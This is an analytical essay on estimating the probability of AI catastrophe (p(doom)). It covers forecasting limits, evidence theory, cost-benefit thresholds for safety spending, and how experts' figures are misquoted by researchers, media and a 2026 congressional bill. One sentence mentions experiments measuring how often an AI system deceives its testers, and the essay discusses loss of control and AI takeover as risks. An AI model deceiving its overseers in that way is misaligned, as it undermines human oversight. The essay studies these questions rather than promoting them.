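Narayanan and Kapoor accept that every forecast from past cases depends on the choice of reference class. In car insurance, they suggest, that choice might change the answer by 20%. For AI extinction, they think we have no reference class for judging whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The best reply is that their argument also undermines very low estimates. If nothing in the past resembles an AI takeover, past cases can't justify any particular estimate, whether 0.01% or 10%.

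A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI companies, governments and advanced AI systems will behave.

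Researchers can test parts of the argument for AI risk, for example by measuring how often an AI system deceives its testers. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* recommends this kind of research, but points out that no tested model connects such results to a probability of extinction. So experiments can give people a reason to raise or lower their estimates, but can't show what the starting estimates should have been.

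Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect, even from a forecaster's record, whether the forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score, you would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

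But these numbers are so large mainly because of how the test works. Only 1% of the questions involve a probability below 1%, and luck affects the two forecasters' scores separately. If both forecasters answered the same questions, and the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough under either rule. Researchers could collect that many questions about rare accidents and diseases, though forecasters who score well on them might not be good at forecasting AI.

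Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because of who chooses to work on AI. They set aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, arguing that anyone who wants to restrict freedom has the burden of proof. A reader objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways", since Narayanan and Kapoor themselves claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. The objection seems right, because if it is too hard to predict whether AI will cause extinction, it should also be hard to predict whether a restriction would make extinction more likely.

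### The number behind a refusal

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that decision-makers rely on forecasts whether or not anyone states them. In congressional hearings on AI, for example, people assume that the risk is large enough to discuss but rarely say how large they think it is. Once a figure is published, critics can say they are much less worried than the experts and explain what the experts missed.

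Karger compares collecting these estimates to the surveys of economic forecasters that have tracked inflation expectations since the 1960s. The comparison is only partly convincing, because economists soon learn how far off their inflation forecasts were, while people estimating the risk of AI catastrophe don't get that feedback. The comparison gives a good reason to track whether opinion about AI is changing, but not to trust the estimates themselves.

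Karger and his critics, Narayanan and Kapoor, agree in part. He accepts that a policymaker can't easily rely on a "black box number" without an explanation, and they praise his tournament for publishing the forecasters' reasoning.

Cosmos Institute replies that governments already manage without such numbers. They prepare for pandemics by funding several approaches, starting with cheap steps that are easy to reverse, and waiting for visible progress before they commit more money. This is sensible, but governments still have to decide how much to spend on each risk. A government that spends ten times as much on pandemics as on AI safety has made a judgement about how the two compare, even if nobody wrote down a probability.

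### Chance and ignorance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes an option between giving a single probability and giving none. Lohn wants experts to separate what they have evidence for from what they don't know.

Suppose you are about to roll a six-sided die but have seen only three of its sides. One has a star and two are blank. You know of one star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6. If all three hidden sides also have stars, the chance is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides have the same proportion of stars as the ones you have seen, you would estimate 1/3.

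The uncertainty about the die comes partly from chance, which determines the side that lands face up, and partly from ignorance of what is on the hidden sides. You could remove that ignorance by turning the die over. Lohn thinks the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance, which a single probability can't show.

His alternative comes from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory. An expert divides 100% between certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then

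Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6, which gives the three answers above.

Lohn applies this to the starting medians in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, which were 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned participants. He shows that the two groups could have had exactly the same Belief.

| Group | C (Belief) | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
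|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

In this version, both groups see equally weak evidence that a catastrophe will happen but disagree about how much evidence there is that it won't. Lohn made up the division to show what is mathematically possible, and he thinks the groups' actual arguments point to different levels of Belief.

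The example also depends heavily on the formula for probability, which leaves ignorance out. Another common method, which splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, would give the sceptics in the table a probability of about 25% and the concerned group about 50%. A person who says 0.1% probably doesn't think of themselves as half ignorant, so nobody should try to work out these three numbers from a stated probability. Lohn avoids this problem by recommending that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe happening and how strong it is against.

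Combining experts' estimates is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If both assign the rest to certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives a Belief of 4.2%. In the same case, another rule, which treats conflict between experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls this variety of results an important shortcoming. These rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, which AI forecasters mostly don't have.

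High Plausibility may mean only that nobody has studied the question, so a government can't set its budget by Plausibility alone.

A simpler way to express ignorance is an imprecise probability, which is a range instead of a single number. The range for the die is 1/6 to 4/6. For AI, someone might say "between 0.1% and 20%". Even a range this wide is enough to make a decision if every number in it leads to the same choice.

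### When the exact number matters

A safety measure is worth its cost if the expected loss it prevents is larger than the cost. The lowest risk at which this is true is

threshold = cost / (share of the risk removed × loss)

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values each life lost at about $10 million, the figure US agencies use when they write ordinary safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

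One hypothetical measure, a testing programme, costs $100 per person and removes a tenth of the risk, so its threshold is $100 / (0.1 × $10 million), or 0.01%. Another, a long halt to AI development, costs $50,000 per person in lost benefits and removes half of the risk, so its threshold is 1%. The table shows the expected loss per person that each measure would prevent if each of several figures from earlier studies were the probability that AI kills everyone.

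| Risk | Testing programme (cost $100) | Long halt (cost $50,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 million (public, "1 in X" form) | $0.03 | $0.17 |
| 0.12% (sceptics) | $1,200 | $6,000 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | $3,800 | $19,000 |
| 2% (public, percentage form) | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| 5% (AI researchers) | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| 20% (concerned group) | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |

The testing programme is worth its cost at every risk estimate from 0.12% to 20%, so people whose estimates differ by a factor of more than 100 should still agree to fund it. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 0.01%. The long halt, however, is worth its cost at the researchers' 5% but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%, so that decision depends heavily on who is right.

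The public's two answers are the most worrying case, because a policy shouldn't depend on how a survey asks people to write a probability. The same people's estimates would justify both measures if they answered in percentages and neither if they answered as "1 in X".

The probability matters more when the question is how much to spend. In Jones's main example, where the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years and spending can remove at most half of it, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. If the risk is 0.5%, the best level is 8.3%. Both amounts are enormous, even though Jones gives no weight to future generations. In some of his scenarios, mainly those where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it, spending isn't worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley, in a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*, also argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more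 on preventing catastrophes, even without special concern for the distant future.

Narayanan and Kapoor see the size of these results as a reason for caution. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would justify drastic policies, so relying on a made-up number could do a lot of damage. They compare some of this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. The comparison works against arguments that put an almost unlimited value on all future people, but it is less convincing against Jones, who assumes a 1% risk and values a life at the same amount as a road safety rule does.

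A better objection is that the calculation assumes the policy works. Someone might think a halt has a 60% chance of halving the risk and a 40% chance of doubling it, perhaps by letting careless developers take the lead. On average, the halt would then raise the risk by a tenth (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1). That person would have reason to oppose it whether the risk is 1% or 20%, and a stronger reason at 20%. Much of the disagreement about AI policy is about what the policies would do, which can't be resolved by estimating p(doom).

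### What the most worried people would ask instead

Some people who think the risk is very high also want to stop using p(doom). *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a post in which Yudkowsky complains that the number doesn't depend on any particular action, that people with the same number may have completely different ideas of how AI will develop, and that most people lack the training to give a meaningful answer.

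Suppose Carla and Dev both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 80%. Carla thinks the risk is 80% whether or not governments sign a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. Dev thinks it is 90% without a treaty and 5% with one, but sees only a 12% chance of a treaty. Their overall estimates are the same, but only Dev has a reason to campaign for a treaty.

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls a single p(doom) "defeatist" for this reason. If most people with high numbers think like Dev, but everyone assumes they think like Carla, people may give up on preventing an avoidable disaster.

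Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy that is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Dev would answer "a treaty", and Carla might say nothing would be enough. These answers are more informative than two answers of 80%, but commenters found problems with the question. It isn't clear whose policy it is about, and the best plan might combine several measures that are each insufficient. Policies also usually reduce a risk without removing it, so people have to decide whether a policy that leaves a 10% chance of extinction "prevents" it. One commenter compared the question to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years.

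Asking researchers for the risk under each of several named policies would avoid most of these problems. The answers would still be probabilities, but they would depend on what people do. Another commenter already works this way, and thinks the useful numbers are those that assume a particular strategy for reducing the risk.

Other people who worry about AI defend p(doom) as it is. They say "50%" is no vaguer than "I'm worried about AI" and is alarming under any usual definition of doom. They also find that many people put the risk at 0.1% or less, which explains a lot of those people's views on policy. So even a rough answer helps show whether someone thinks the risk is serious or negligible.

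The calculation above supports this defence up to a point. Even if someone's 50% is ten times too high, the correct figure is still well above the 1% threshold for the long halt. But the threshold assumes that everyone dies. If the 50% is mostly the chance that humans live comfortably under AI rule, the loss is not $10 million per person. It isn't obvious what the loss would be, so it is hard to say what the halt would be worth.

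### What survives the retelling

Most people who use the figures don't make this kind of calculation. They quote someone else's number, and often lose part of its meaning.

The economists Growiec and Prettner take some of their figures from the *List of p(doom) values* published by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development. PauseAI warns that people define doom differently and often give no time frame. Growiec and Prettner use p(doom) to mean extinction, and they put both Hinton and Christiano at "about 50%". But PauseAI notes that Hinton recently called *good* outcomes "kinda 50-50", so the remaining half could include bad outcomes other than extinction. Christiano's closest figure is 46%, which is his probability that humanity irreversibly ruins its future. He gave only 20% to most humans dying within ten years of building powerful AI.

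These errors don't affect Growiec and Prettner's main result, because that result is about how much risk society should accept, not how large the risk is. The errors would matter to a reader who used the paper as a source for what Hinton and Christiano believe.

Jones is more careful with the 2023 survey of AI researchers, reporting that the median was 5% or 10% depending on the question. He doesn't mention that the direct questions also covered permanent disempowerment, although his model treats the risk as one of death. He also writes that many experts see a risk of at least 0.3% "over the next decade", while the survey's questions about extinction either had no deadline or allowed 100 years. His main example partly allows for both problems by using 1%, well below the survey's medians. An article in the newspaper DT Next conveyed the uncertainty by calling his inputs "estimates, or guesstimates".

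Yudkowsky and Soares's website opens its list of expert opinions with the finding that 48% of researchers gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance. The number is accurate for 2022, but it fell to 38% by 2023, and the page omits that the question assumed that high-level machine intelligence would arrive.

When Axios listed several p(doom) figures in September 2026, it included the most important warning, that people mean different outcomes by "doom". But for most of the figures, it didn't say which outcome the person meant, so readers couldn't use the warning to compare them.

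A 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress to stop the construction of new AI data centres also quotes Hinton as seeing a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will "wipe us out". The bill gives no date or condition for the estimate and leaves out his remark that such estimates are only a gut feeling. The House version went to committee in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

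Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced the legislation with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, left out the percentage in his newspaper article *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, writing instead that Hinton sees "a real chance" of AI wiping out humanity. In a Senate speech reported by Giella (2026) in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, he accepted that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". His argument requires only that the risk be high enough to justify a ban, not an exact probability. But it also requires some reason to think that a ban would make people safer and that this protection is worth more than the benefits they would give up.

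Narayanan and Kapoor complain that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Hinton's estimate followed almost exactly that path, from a gut feeling to 10–20% to "a real chance". The last step probably made the claim more accurate, since "a real chance" doesn't imply that anyone has measured the risk. The argument for the bill also depended little on the percentage. Sanders would probably still want to stop data centre construction if Hinton had said 2%, because he is also concerned about jobs, privacy and electricity prices.
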